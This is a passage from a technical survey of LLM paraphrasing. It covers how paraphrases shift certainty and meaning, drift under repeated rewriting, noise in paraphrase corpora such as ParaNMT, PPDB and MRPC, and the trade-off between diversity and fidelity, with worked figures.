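| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
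| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Between 37.5% and 64.0% of the paraphrased findings changed in certainty, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. In one finding, the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini changed "may be" to "is". Most models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain findings but lowered that of only 20–50% of the most certain ones, so the greater room for cautious sentences to become confident doesn't explain the imbalance.

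Belem and colleagues suggest that radiology sentences changed less because they describe one patient, about whom the model has no prior knowledge. The prompts may also have contributed. The prompt for paraphrasing the findings instructed the model to avoid copying phrases from the text, which encourages it to replace a phrase like "may be". The radiology prompt had no such instruction.

Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. On radiology paraphrases, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of sentences, against 29.1% for the much smaller Haiku. Instructions to preserve the meaning and degree of certainty, and not to hallucinate, lowered the average rate of certainty changes in paraphrased findings from 50.6% to 40.1%. With these instructions, increases and decreases became about equally common, so the average certainty of the outputs could look right even though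 the certainty of two in five findings had changed.

### Why greedy decoding made it worse

These results come from sampling at temperature 1. When Belem and colleagues repeated with greedy decoding the work on scientific findings, distortion rose by 9–20%, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty. This may seem odd, since a lower temperature normally produces more careful output.

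A likely explanation is that the model often gives the confident wording the highest probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the source has "may be" and the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "may be" 0.4. Sampling keeps the cautious wording in 40% of outputs, but greedy decoding always produces "is". When the correct wording is the more probable one, as in the earlier example of the patient who did not vomit, greedy decoding avoids the error. A low temperature therefore makes improbable mistakes rarer and probable ones more frequent.

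### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, Belem and colleagues had 129 annotators compare 240 of the pairs. Each annotator judged 20 pairs, so each pair received about eleven opinions. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25), but the model tracked the average opinion better than a typical annotator did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). It is therefore a fair substitute for a single reader, though one verdict on one pair is weak evidence.

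The low agreement makes the size of the rates more doubtful than their direction. The measure counts any detected difference, however slight, so a noisy judge will report changes where there are none. In an early test with a simpler prompt, the judge found a difference in 13 of 100 pairs written to be equally certain. Counting only the "Clearly" verdicts lowers the rates for news rewriting from 44–75% to 4–16%.

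Random noise, however, would produce about as many increases as decreases. A bias in the judge could still explain the imbalance, but a classifier trained on human ratings of certainty also found more increases than decreases for four of the five models when they paraphrased findings. The classifier put the overall rate of changes at 25–36%. The conclusion that most rewriters tend to make claims sound surer is therefore safer than the conclusion that half of all paraphrases distort certainty.

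### A simple model of repeated rewriting

Meaning drift is the build-up of changes when a generator rewrites its own output again and again. In the simplest model, each step changes the meaning with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and no later step repairs the damage. The share of texts that keep their meaning through k steps is then

(1 − p)^k

If each rewrite had an 8% chance of changing a text's meaning, roughly the rate that Chataigner and colleagues' figures imply for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, 66% of texts would keep their meaning after five rewrites and 19% after twenty.

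Belem and colleagues' data depart from this model. They had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original source. In radiology, Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If the risk had stayed at 20% per step, the formula would give

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The scientific findings depart further. Most of their changes came with the first paraphrase, and the rates then stayed almost level.

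One reason is that some sentences change more easily than others. Suppose that half of them have a 40% chance of changing at each step and the other half never change. The rate after one step is 20%, as for Claude, but after five it is only 46%, because most of the sentences that can change have already done so. The real difference between sentences is probably less extreme. A later paraphrase can also restore a "may" that an earlier one removed, which the formula rules out.

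The radiology sentences may have continued to change because they started with more hedges that could be removed. They contained 4.84 words or phrases such as "could" and "suggest" per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the findings, though part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected the sentences. In one chain of rewrites, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" became infiltrates that "are suggested by" the image, and then infiltration that "is evidenced by" it.

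### Paraphrases that go in circles

Repeated paraphrasing also tends to run out of new wordings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds, each time passing on the most probable of ten candidates. The outputs soon alternated between two similar forms, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. The researchers scored this resemblance as 1 minus the average edit distance, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B, the least repetitive, scored 0.60. Switching between prompts or models did not stop the alternation.

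After the first round, the models mostly swapped synonyms. This may help explain the findings, since the first paraphrase replaces the human author's wording with the model's own, leaving less to change in later rounds.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, followed chains of repeated rewriting for 50 steps from 450 opening sentences. With greedy decoding, the output depends only on the previous sentence, so once a sentence recurs, the chain repeats forever. The cycle adds no new errors but keeps any made before it began. Qwen2.5 alternated harmlessly between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Starting from the same sentence, Llama 3.1 alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue", and never returned to "we".

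With sampling, the chains went on producing new sentences for much longer. *Drift No More?*, a 2025 study of conversations with LLMs that also includes rewriting tasks, found that the distance from the starting point levelled off instead of growing without limit. But a text can lose its original meaning long before that distance levels off.

### Longer texts and harder edits

Passages of 100–200 words drift further than single sentences. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used small open models to translate such passages from English into another language and back 100 times. In one original news report, a lorry driver paid a fine after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round trip through Thai with Llama 3.1 8B, the report described a bus paying a fine of $50,000. By the hundredth, it described a small car receiving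 $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock. Drift was much slower through French, German or Dutch.

The researchers also had models rephrase 30 news texts in English and told them to preserve the full meaning. The share of claims in the output that the original supported was still falling at step 100. This score doesn't count omissions, so it understates the loss. Length partly explains the difference from the cycles seen in single sentences, since Geng and colleagues found that whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly.

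In a test with French as the pivot, a low temperature limited the loss of accuracy. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dipped in the first two round trips and then held steady, while at temperature 1 it kept falling. Greedy decoding had the opposite effect on certainty, but the two results are compatible. Turning a lorry into a bus probably has a low probability under the model, so a low temperature suppresses that mistake, but turning "may be" into "is" can be the most probable choice, which greedy decoding selects.

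Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors build up in office work. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, from accounting ledgers to sheet music. A model makes a complex edit, such as splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense, and is then told to reverse it. If both steps are correct, the result matches the original document. Each kind of document has its own program for scoring the result, because general similarity measures missed many errors.

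The researchers tested 19 models over 20 interactions, or ten such round trips. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. These figures don't transfer to paraphrase, because splitting and merging files is much harder than rewording a sentence, and the models also had to ignore irrelevant documents. Newer models have also overtaken the ones tested. In the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the final score rose from 14.7% to 71.5%.

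DELEGATE-52 does allow a closer test of the survival formula. Most of the loss came from sudden failures, in which a document lost at least ten points in one round trip. GPT-5.4 had such a failure in 13.9% of runs on the first round trip. At a constant risk, the share of runs with at least one failure after ten round trips would be

1 − 0.861¹⁰ ≈ 78%

The actual share was 55%. By the end, the risk of failure per round trip had fallen to about 5% among the runs that had not yet failed. The documents that survived longest were probably the easiest, and the later round trips often repeated edits the model had already made successfully.

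### Perturbation sets built from paraphrases of paraphrases

A developer who wants five rewordings of a sentence can paraphrase the source five times, or paraphrase it once and feed each output back in. Suppose again that each step has an 8% chance of changing the meaning. If the developer always starts from the source, 8% of the members of the set will be faulty on average. In a chain, every member after an error inherits it, so the average share under the simple model is

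[(1 − 0.92) + (1 − 0.92²) + … + (1 − 0.92⁵)] / 5 ≈ 22%

The chance that the set contains at least one faulty member is 34% either way. The 22% is probably too high, since the risk tends to fall after the first steps. If all the risk came at the first step, only 8% of chains would contain a faulty member, but in those cases all five members would be faulty. Claude's radiology paraphrases fall between these extremes: the fifth in a chain is twice as likely as the first to sound more certain than the source.

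Repeated paraphrasing risks changing the meaning, yet it adds less variety than the number of rounds suggests. When Wang and colleagues tested it on paragraphs with GPT-4o mini, versions two rounds apart differed by an average edit distance of about 0.20, compared with 0.68 between a source and its direct paraphrase. Five rounds may therefore produce little more than two distinct wordings with a few synonyms exchanged. Raising the temperature gives more variety, but also more of the factual drift that Mohamed and colleagues observed.

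Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, had crowdworkers shorten 16 medical abstracts, either directly from the original or in stages, each from the previous person's summary. At the same final length, the staged summaries were more than 15 percentage points less likely to fully preserve the study's conclusion. But when the previous summary was good, the next was about as accurate for most kinds of information as a summary made from the original. The size of the gap between staged and direct summaries does not apply to paraphrase, because shortening forces people to leave things out.

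This suggests checking each paraphrase against the original source, as well as the previous version, before using it as the next input. A checker that tolerates small differences could accept every step from "could represent" to "are suggested by" to "is evidenced by", and so put a definite finding in the perturbation set of a tentative one.

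## Noise in the pairs that paraphrase models learn from

A sequence-to-sequence paraphraser learns from thousands or millions of sentence pairs, and in the largest collections nobody has read most of them. Developers pair sentences when some sign, such as a shared translation, suggests that they mean the same thing. Some of the pairs still differ in meaning, and a model trained on them learns to make the same kinds of change.

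### How the corpora are made

ParaNMT pairs English sentences, many of them film subtitles, with machine translations of their Czech counterparts. The paired sentences can differ in meaning because the subtitle was a free translation, the translation system made a mistake, or the Czech sentence was matched with the wrong English one in the corpus. In one pair, "tons and tons of guys" corresponds to "dozens of men".

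In *ParaNMT-50M*, Wieting and Gimpel (2017) gave each pair a similarity score, divided the scores into five ranges and had two experts rate 100 pairs from each. In the lowest range, 92% of the pairs were not equivalent, but 94% of the translations had no grammatical errors, so a fluency check would have missed the problem. Weighting the ratings by the number of pairs in each range gives an estimate that, across the whole corpus, about 56% of pairs have the same meaning apart from unimportant details, 28% differ in something important, and 16% are not equivalent at all.

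The Paraphrase Database (PPDB) contains words, phrases and grammatical patterns instead of whole sentences. In *PPDB*, Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch extracted over 220 million English pairs by pivoting, which treats two phrases as paraphrases if translators have used the same foreign phrase for both. *PPDB 2.0*, by Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues, illustrates this with "incarcerated" and "put in prison", which share the German translation "festgenommen". Even this example is inexact, because the German word means "arrested". The database's original ranking put "embayments" first among the paraphrases of "berries", probably because the French word "baies" means both berries and bays.

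Pavlick and colleagues collected human ratings of every paraphrase that the database lists for 100 phrases from Wikipedia. Only 16% averaged at least 3 out of 5, and 4% averaged at least 4. The better pairs are mostly near the top of the ranking. Pavlick, Bos and colleagues found in *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing* that equivalence was the most common relation in the smallest release, which has about 700,000 pairs. In the largest release, which has over 77 million, the two phrases in most pairs were independent of each other. The database also contains opposites, such as "nobody" and "someone".

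Opusparcus applies pivoting to whole sentences from film and television subtitles in six languages. Creutz's *Open Subtitles Paraphrase Corpus for Six Languages* shows how a shared translation can lose a detail. "I was taken from my family when I was a boy" and "I was taken from my family" are both paired with the same French subtitle, which doesn't mention a boy. Misalignment causes worse errors. One corpus matched "We're staying in the army" with the French "Aah", which made the English "Aah" look like a paraphrase of the sentence.

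Creutz found that combining scores from several languages can reduce these errors, since a pair produced by misalignment in one corpus is unlikely to recur in the others. Creutz then used about 1,000 hand-rated pairs per language to estimate the accuracy at each point in the ranking. About 95% of the million highest-ranked English pairs are "good" or "mostly good" paraphrases, compared with about 75% of the top seven million. "Mostly good" allows one sentence to be more specific than the other. Developers who download the corpus from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, have to choose an estimated accuracy between 60% and 100%.

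Question sites provide pairs that users or staff have marked as duplicates. Two such collections are Quora's and the much larger WikiAnswers, also known as Paralex, which has about 18 million pairs according to Zhou and Bhat. A site merges two questions if one answer will do for both, which is closer to the intent test than to mutual entailment. For example, a question about cheap flights to Rome in May might count as a duplicate of one about cheap flights to Rome.

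### News reports of the same event

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) is much smaller, but people judged every pair. In *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, Dolan and Brockett (2005) used heuristics and a classifier to find similar sentences in news articles on the same topic. Human judges accepted 67% of the 5,801 candidate pairs as equivalent.

Two news reports of the same event usually include different details. Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, cite a pair that judges accepted as a paraphrase even though one sentence has a share price rising $2.11 to $21.51 and the other has it rising $1.63 to $21.03. Liu and Soh blame vague instructions and the generic tags that the judges saw in place of some names and quantities. They found at least one mismatched name or quantity in 77% of the roughly 3,900 accepted pairs.

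Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *ParaTag*, applied a stricter test by having annotators mark every phrase in either sentence that had no counterpart in the other. Of 1,604 MRPC pairs labelled as paraphrases, about 90% had at least one such phrase. In one pair about a Linux kernel release, "most customers" appears only in one sentence and "major Linux distributors" only in the other.

Labels in this 90% can still be useful, because the annotators marked every difference, important or not. A missing "most customers", for example, would rarely change a label in topic classification. But most of the targets in such pairs add details, and Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on them could learn to add "Linux" whenever the input contains "kernel".

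The table compares the results of the human checks. The tests differ too much for the percentages to rank the corpora.

| Corpus | Size | Test | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaNMT (Wieting and Gimpel) | Over 50 million sentence pairs | Same meaning, apart from unimportant details | About 56% |
| PPDB (Pavlick and colleagues) | Over 220 million phrase pairs and patterns | Average rating of at least 3 out of 5 | 16%, for 100 phrases |
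| Opusparcus, English (Creutz) | 1 million or 7 million sentence pairs, depending on the cut-off | Good or mostly good | 95% or 75% |
| MRPC (Wang and colleagues) | About 3,900 pairs labelled as paraphrases | Every phrase has a counterpart | About 10% of 1,604 |

### From noisy pairs to changed meanings

Training by maximum likelihood makes the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. Suppose that 10% of the target sentences add a detail that is not in the source, and that nothing in the source indicates which ones. If the model adds a detail with probability θ, this choice contributes an average loss of

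−0.1 · ln θ − 0.9 · ln(1 − θ)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when θ = 0.1. A more faithful model that added details only 1% of the time would have a loss of 0.47, so training would push it back toward 10%. A perfectly fitted model that samples its outputs therefore adds details in about 10% of them. Real models don't fit their data perfectly, and some of their errors have other causes, but better fitting alone would not remove this error.

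Beam search changes the error rate because it looks for the most probable output instead of drawing one at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 faithful wordings have a probability of 3% each. If the remaining 10% is spread over thousands of unrelated sentences, each of them is less probable than any faithful wording, and beam search avoids the errors entirely. But if a single unfaithful sentence has a probability of 5%, beam search chooses it every time. Random misalignments mostly produce scattered errors, while a detail that translators regularly leave out is more likely to concentrate probability on one unfaithful sentence.

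Sjöblom, Creutz and Scherrer (2020), in *Paraphrase Generation and Evaluation on Colloquial-Style Sentences*, provide a partial test. They trained models on Opusparcus pairs of which an estimated 70% were true paraphrases, decoded with beam search, and rated the outputs themselves. For sentences that were not in the training data, the share of good or mostly good outputs from their main model was:

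- 93% in English
- 78% in Swedish
- 72% in German
- 67% in Finnish
- 64% in French

The English result is far better than the training data, as one would expect if beam search had removed scattered errors, but the French and Finnish results are no better. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because French had the second-largest training set and the lowest accuracy. Each figure is based on about 150 sentences, and only one person rated the German, French and Swedish outputs.

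The models also often reused sentences from their training set. In English, only about 5% of the main model's outputs for unseen inputs were new sentences. Sjöblom and colleagues consider this strategy fairly successful, but one of their examples of success turns "I am a citizen of the Federation" into "I'm an American citizen". This is an alteration under the strict test, so some of the outputs they counted as correct would fail it.

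### Filtering the pairs

The simplest remedy is to discard pairs with a low similarity score. If a developer kept only the highest of Wieting and Gimpel's five score ranges, the share of pairs with the same meaning would rise from about 56% to 86%. But the filter would also discard about 41% of the pairs with the same meaning, and 14% of the pairs it kept would still be faulty or doubtful.

The share of valid pairs lost to filtering rises steeply as the target accuracy approaches 100%. Alkurdi, Sarioglu and Amasyali, in *Semantic Similarity Based Filtering for Turkish Paraphrase Dataset Creation*, made Turkish pairs by translating the English side of three English–Turkish corpora. Before filtering, native speakers accepted 66% of the pairs from TED talks, 71% of those from subtitles and 88% of those from Tatoeba, a collection of sentences and translations by volunteers. The researchers compared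 four similarity models and, for each, set a threshold at which 95% of the remaining pairs were valid. The best model kept only 27–46% of the valid pairs. The loss was greatest for Tatoeba, where raising accuracy from 88% to 95% discarded nearly three quarters of the valid pairs.

Some errors pass any threshold on Wieting and Gimpel's score, which averages the word vectors in each sentence and compares the two averages. An average ignores word order, so "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" get a perfect score.

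An entailment filter instead keeps a pair only if each side entails the other. Pavlick and colleagues trained a classifier to label the entailment relations in PPDB. In their published counts, 9% of about 5,000 test pairs were equivalent. Keeping only the pairs that the classifier labelled equivalent would raise this share to 70% but discard 17% of the equivalent pairs.

The classifier labelled 26% of opposites as equivalent when it relied on how words occur in English text, since words like "open" and "close" appear in similar contexts. The figure fell to 6% when it relied on translations, because opposites rarely share one, and to 2% when it used all its information. These figures are for short phrases, and a filter has more chances to overlook a difference between whole sentences.

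A filter can also make the data noisier if it selects for something other than meaning. To discourage copying, Sjöblom and colleagues trained a version of their main model only on pairs whose wording differed by at least ten character edits. English accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, and Swedish from 78% to 58%. These training sets were also less than half the size, so the researchers' other experiment, which used every pair in only one direction, provides a useful comparison. It halved the number of examples without selecting for different wording, and accuracy was 94% in English and 67% in Swedish. In English, then, the choice of pairs did the damage, while in Swedish the smaller number of examples probably contributed. Pairs that differ only slightly are the ones most likely to be true paraphrases, so removing them leaves a higher share of errors. (They also teach the model little variety.)

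### Hard negatives

Another remedy is to show a model pairs that look alike but differ in meaning, known as hard negatives. Ordinary corpora contain few of them. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found only about 1,000 pairs of questions in the Quora collection with exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A classifier trained on this data can do well by treating any two questions with the same words as equivalent.

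Zhang and colleagues made negative examples by swapping words of the same type within a sentence and keeping the results that a language model found plausible. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" Most swaps changed the meaning, so they added positive examples by translating sentences into German and back. They kept only the translations that shared most of their words with the source, and human raters accepted 94.9% of them. This is a good result for round-trip translation, but the filter had already removed the translations with the most rewording.

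The language model BERT, fine-tuned as a classifier on Quora pairs, scored over 90% on Quora's own test but only 33% on word-swapped Quora questions. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the score on word-swapped questions to 85% without lowering the score on Quora's test.

Removing noise from the ordinary pairs also helps, though less. Liu and Soh relabelled 2,064 of the accepted MRPC pairs as non-paraphrases and corrected a mismatched quantity in 476 others. They then tested two classifiers on PAWS using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed paraphrases and false alarms. The larger model scored 31 after training on the original MRPC, 55 after training on the corrected version and 94 after training on PAWS itself. It outscored the smaller model when both were trained on the corrected data. On the original data it fell below the smaller model's 35, apparently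 because it had fitted the faulty labels more closely.

The main drawback of PAWS is the human labour it required. Five people judged each of roughly 88,500 pairs. At about 24 seconds per judgement, that would take almost 3,000 hours. PAWS also focuses mostly on word order and includes few changes to numbers or negation.

Hard negatives improve the classifier that filters a generator's training pairs or rejects its outputs, and how many non-paraphrases remain depends on that classifier. They don't directly improve a generator trained by maximum likelihood, because it learns only from pairs that are supposed to be paraphrases.

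### Pairs written by an LLM

Developers can now have an LLM write the second sentence of each pair from the first. The source then can't be paired with an unrelated subtitle, and the remaining errors come from the LLM. *ParaFusion* (2024) presents a large English dataset made with an LLM and designed for more varied vocabulary and sentence structure than the older corpora. The paper rates the Wikipedia part of PAWS well above other datasets for quality but finds its sentence structures too uniform.

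In an early check, Wang and colleagues showed GPT-3 twenty MRPC pairs at a time and had it write new ones. In a first set of 21,471 pairs, which included the MRPC pairs themselves, only 9.5% had no unmatched phrases. They then trained a model to mark unmatched phrases and selected 7,200 GPT-3 pairs in which it found none. Human annotators agreed for only 47.6% of these.

Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was not good at paraphrasing. But their early prompts used MRPC pairs as examples, and about 90% of such pairs had unmatched phrases, so GPT-3 may partly have been copying that pattern. They also kept only pairs with little overlap in wording, which tends to favour larger changes. The result is therefore more useful as a warning about noisy examples in prompts than as a measure of what LLMs can do. Current models are also far more capable than GPT-3.

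About 8% of the paraphrases that Chataigner and colleagues collected from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 2025 changed the meaning of the original, so training pairs made from similar outputs without filtering might contain about as much noise. The 8% is lower than the 30% in Sjöblom and colleagues' training data, although the tests differ. Belem and colleagues found in 2026 that at least 37% of paraphrased scientific findings changed in certainty, as judged by another LLM. A filter that checks only facts would keep most of those pairs.

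An LLM's errors also tend to be concentrated in a few kinds of change, unlike random misalignments. If an LLM usually turns "may be" into "is", a smaller model trained on its pairs learns to prefer "is" as well. With beam search, the smaller model can then make the change almost every time, more often than the LLM did. Adding more pairs from the same LLM would not help, because they would contain the same change. Pairs from several LLMs would help only if the LLMs had different habits, but most of the five models in Belem and colleagues' study leaned toward greater certainty.

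## The trade-off between diversity and fidelity

A generator can avoid every error described so far by returning the source unchanged. The copy is faithful, but it is useless as training data or as a test of a classifier. Each change of wording makes the output more useful but may also change its meaning. If each replaced word independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, an output with one replacement would keep its meaning 98% of the time, and an output with ten replacements 82% of the time.

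The risk per change also tends to rise, because the easy replacements run out. In "The patient took two tablets on Monday and did not vomit", a generator can safely write "pills" for "tablets". To change much more, it has to rearrange the clauses or reword "two", "Monday" and "did not vomit". Bandel, Aharonov and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Controlled Paraphrase Generation*, note that names and numbers are especially hard to replace, so some sentences have far fewer faithful rewordings than others. They also plotted question pairs from WikiAnswers by similarity of meaning and difference of wording, and found very few that were high on both. A model trained on such data therefore has few examples of extensive but faithful rewording to learn from.

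### Scoring both at once

Researchers often combine the two goals in a single score called iBLEU. It builds on BLEU, which measures how many of an output's words, and sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in another text. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the other text. iBLEU rewards overlap with a reference, which is a paraphrase from the dataset, and subtracts overlap with the source:

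iBLEU = α · BLEU(output, reference) − (1 − α) · BLEU(output, source)

*Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing* (Hosking and Lapata, 2021) sets α to 0.7. The table applies the paper's formula to the sentence about the patient, with "On Monday the patient took two tablets and had no vomiting" as the only reference. All scores are out of 100 and ignore capitals and punctuation.

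| Output | BLEU with reference | BLEU with source | iBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient took two tablets on Monday and did not vomit. (a copy) | 41.7 | 100 | −0.8 |
| The patient took two pills on Monday and did not vomit. | 29.0 | 70.2 | −0.8 |
| On Monday the patient took two tablets and had vomiting. | 81.8 | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| On Monday the patient took two tablets and had no vomiting. | 100 | 41.7 | 57.5 |

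The output that reverses the report's meaning scores 45 points higher than the safe paraphrase. Its missing "no" lowers its score by 13 points compared with the reference, but BLEU counts "no" like any other word. The safe paraphrase scores no better than a copy because "pills" reduces its overlap with both the reference and the source. With more references, the safe paraphrase would be more likely to match one. Hosking and Lapata had an average of 5.6 references per group of WikiAnswers questions but only 1.3 for Quora.

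Some newer scores don't need a reference. BERT-iBLEU, which *SMCLM* (2025) uses to evaluate a paraphrase model, rewards outputs that are close in meaning to the source, as measured by the language model BERT, and penalizes shared wording. This would raise the score of the sentence with "pills". It may not lower the score of the one with "had vomiting" much, since embeddings often place a statement close to its negation.

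### Four paraphrasers and 200 questions

Hosking and Lapata also had people judge the two goals separately. They compared four models:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses a question into a vector and generates a paraphrase from it.
- SEPARATOR, their own model, keeps the meaning of a question and chooses a new form for it.
- Latent BoW predicts which words the paraphrase should contain before writing it.
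- DiPS searches many candidates for ones that are close in meaning to the source but different in wording.

Crowdworkers saw a question with paraphrases by two of the models, and chose which paraphrase better kept the meaning and which differed more from the original. The study used 200 questions, half from WikiAnswers and half from Quora, with three judgements per comparison. The VAE kept the meaning best but varied the wording least. SEPARATOR varied the wording most and came second on meaning.

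In *ReproHum*, Arvan and Parde (2025) had new crowdworkers repeat the judgements of meaning on the original outputs, and got the same ranking. The table shows their results beside Hosking and Lapata's scores for overlap with the source, where a lower score means more varied wording. The share of exact copies comes from a second reproduction, Steen and Markert's *ReproHum #0744-02* (2025).

| Model | Overlap with source, WikiAnswers | Overlap with source, Quora | iBLEU, WikiAnswers | Exact copies | Comparisons won on meaning |
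|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 66.1 | 35.3 | 8.4 | 46% | 78.5% |
| SEPARATOR | 35.4 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 7% | 50.7% |
| Latent BoW | 35.9 | 29.0 | 13.7 | 12% | 43.3% |
| DiPS | 29.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 | 2% | 27.5% |

The VAE and DiPS have almost the same iBLEU on WikiAnswers, although people preferred the VAE's paraphrases on meaning far more often. A single score can't distinguish a model that copies from one that changes the meaning.

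The VAE did well in large part because it copied. If it won every comparison in which it had copied the question, it would need to win only about 60% of the others to reach 78.5%. DiPS often produced a placeholder for an unknown word, which made questions hard to understand. Steen and Markert wrote a simple rule that prefers a copy, then an output without a placeholder, and otherwise chooses at random. The rule gave scores close to those of the human judges, and the order changed only for SEPARATOR and Latent BoW, which were close anyway. The ranking is therefore reliable, but it reflects faults that current models rarely have.

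SEPARATOR's errors are more typical of a model that aims for variety. It has to squeeze a whole question into vectors of fixed size, and details can get lost on the way. It changed a 1988 Ford into a 1992 Ford, and turned "What do Hondurans do for a living?" into "What do Hondurans eat?" Choosing a suitable form is another difficulty, since a form that works for one question may not work for another. When Hosking and Lapata gave the model a form known to suit the question, its iBLEU on WikiAnswers doubled to 30. (They took the form from the reference itself, which also made a match with the reference more likely.)

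### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

If we plot fidelity against diversity for every setting of a generator, the points form a curve that usually slopes down. Some control methods only move the generator along this curve, while others raise the curve, giving more fidelity at the same diversity.

Raising the temperature mostly trades fidelity for diversity. So does raising the penalty in *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation* (2020), which lowers the probability of output that repeats sequences from the source. A higher penalty gives more varied wording, at some risk to the meaning. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes similar controls for a model that refines a whole sentence from random noise instead of writing it token by token. Choosing at random among tokens close to the predicted ones increases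 diversity, and stronger guidance by the source should increase fidelity.

Such controls also allow fair comparisons between models. A model that changes little of the text will look more faithful than one that changes a lot, even if the second would be better at the same level of diversity. The 2020 study therefore adjusted its penalty until its outputs were as varied as the competing model's before asking people to rate them.

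Filtering the training data can make paraphrases more diverse but much less faithful. When Sjöblom and colleagues trained only on pairs with clearly different wording, exact copies fell from 34% to 14% for English sentences already seen in training, while correct outputs fell only from 100% to 98%. In Swedish, copies fell from 19% to 1%, but correct outputs fell from 100% to 79%. The Swedish training set had also shrunk, and each accuracy figure is based on about 50 sentences.

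Another approach is to keep all the training data and label it with control tokens. Bandel and colleagues scored every training pair for similarity of meaning, difference in sentence structure and difference in words. They put the three scores in front of the source sentence as special tokens and trained T5 to produce the other sentence. The model learned what a pair with very similar meaning and very different words looks like, even though most pairs were worse. A user can then request high values for all three.

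Because some sentences are harder to paraphrase than others, a second model predicts the typical scores for each source sentence, and the user asks for scores a certain amount above them. Moderate requests worked as intended, increasing diversity while reducing similarity only slightly. When the requests went too far beyond the typical values, the outputs became less diverse again.

Diversity and similarity still moved in opposite directions as the settings changed. But with well-chosen settings, the model scored higher on both than an ordinary T5 trained on the same data, so control tokens did improve the trade-off. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Bandel and colleagues measured similarity with BLEURT, the same score they had used for the control tokens. A model trained this way could learn to produce sentences that BLEURT overrates, such as "Fracture a leg!" for "Break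 a leg!"

Re-ranking works after generation. The developer samples many candidates and keeps those that score best. Suppose that a bold setting changes the meaning in 20% of outputs, and that a checker rejects 90% of these and 5% of the faithful ones. The share of faulty outputs among those that remain is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

A cautious setting with an error rate of 8% and no checker would be less varied and less faithful. The improvement depends entirely on the checker. Re-ranking for anything other than meaning can make the outputs worse, as it did when Rezaei and Blanco selected paraphrases that contained no negation.

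### Have LLMs removed the trade-off?

LLMs have clearly improved this trade-off. When the small open model Mistral 7B is given only an instruction, its rewordings of WikiAnswers questions have a BLEU overlap of 14 with the source, compared with 35 for SEPARATOR. A model trained to recognize entailment gives Mistral's outputs an average of 88 out of 100, compared with 61 for SEPARATOR and 97 for exact copies, though entailment is only a rough guide for questions. iBLEU does not reflect this improvement. With α at 0.7, Mistral scores 5 and SEPARATOR 15, because Mistral's wording differs from the references as well as from the source.

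The trade-off still appears when a model is prompted to make a difficult change. In the study by Vahtola and colleagues, GPT-4 made the requested kind of change only 69.6% of the time and often made a simpler one instead. When asked to replace a verb with its converse, as in "buy" and "sell", it sometimes switched to the passive, as in "buy" and "be bought". This kept the meaning but produced less variety than the prompt was meant to.

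Chataigner and colleagues compared formal rewordings with synonyms and found that the kind of change matters as well as the amount. A developer may therefore get more variety at the same risk by combining several kinds of safe change than by making more changes of one kind.

Temperature seems to have little effect on fidelity at low to moderate settings and more at higher ones. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) tested GPT-4o's imitations of news articles at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2. The imitations added the least diversity at 0.2 and the most at 1.2. The features measured in the imitations were very similar at the three lower temperatures, but at 1.2 the imitations tended to contain fewer numbers and names.

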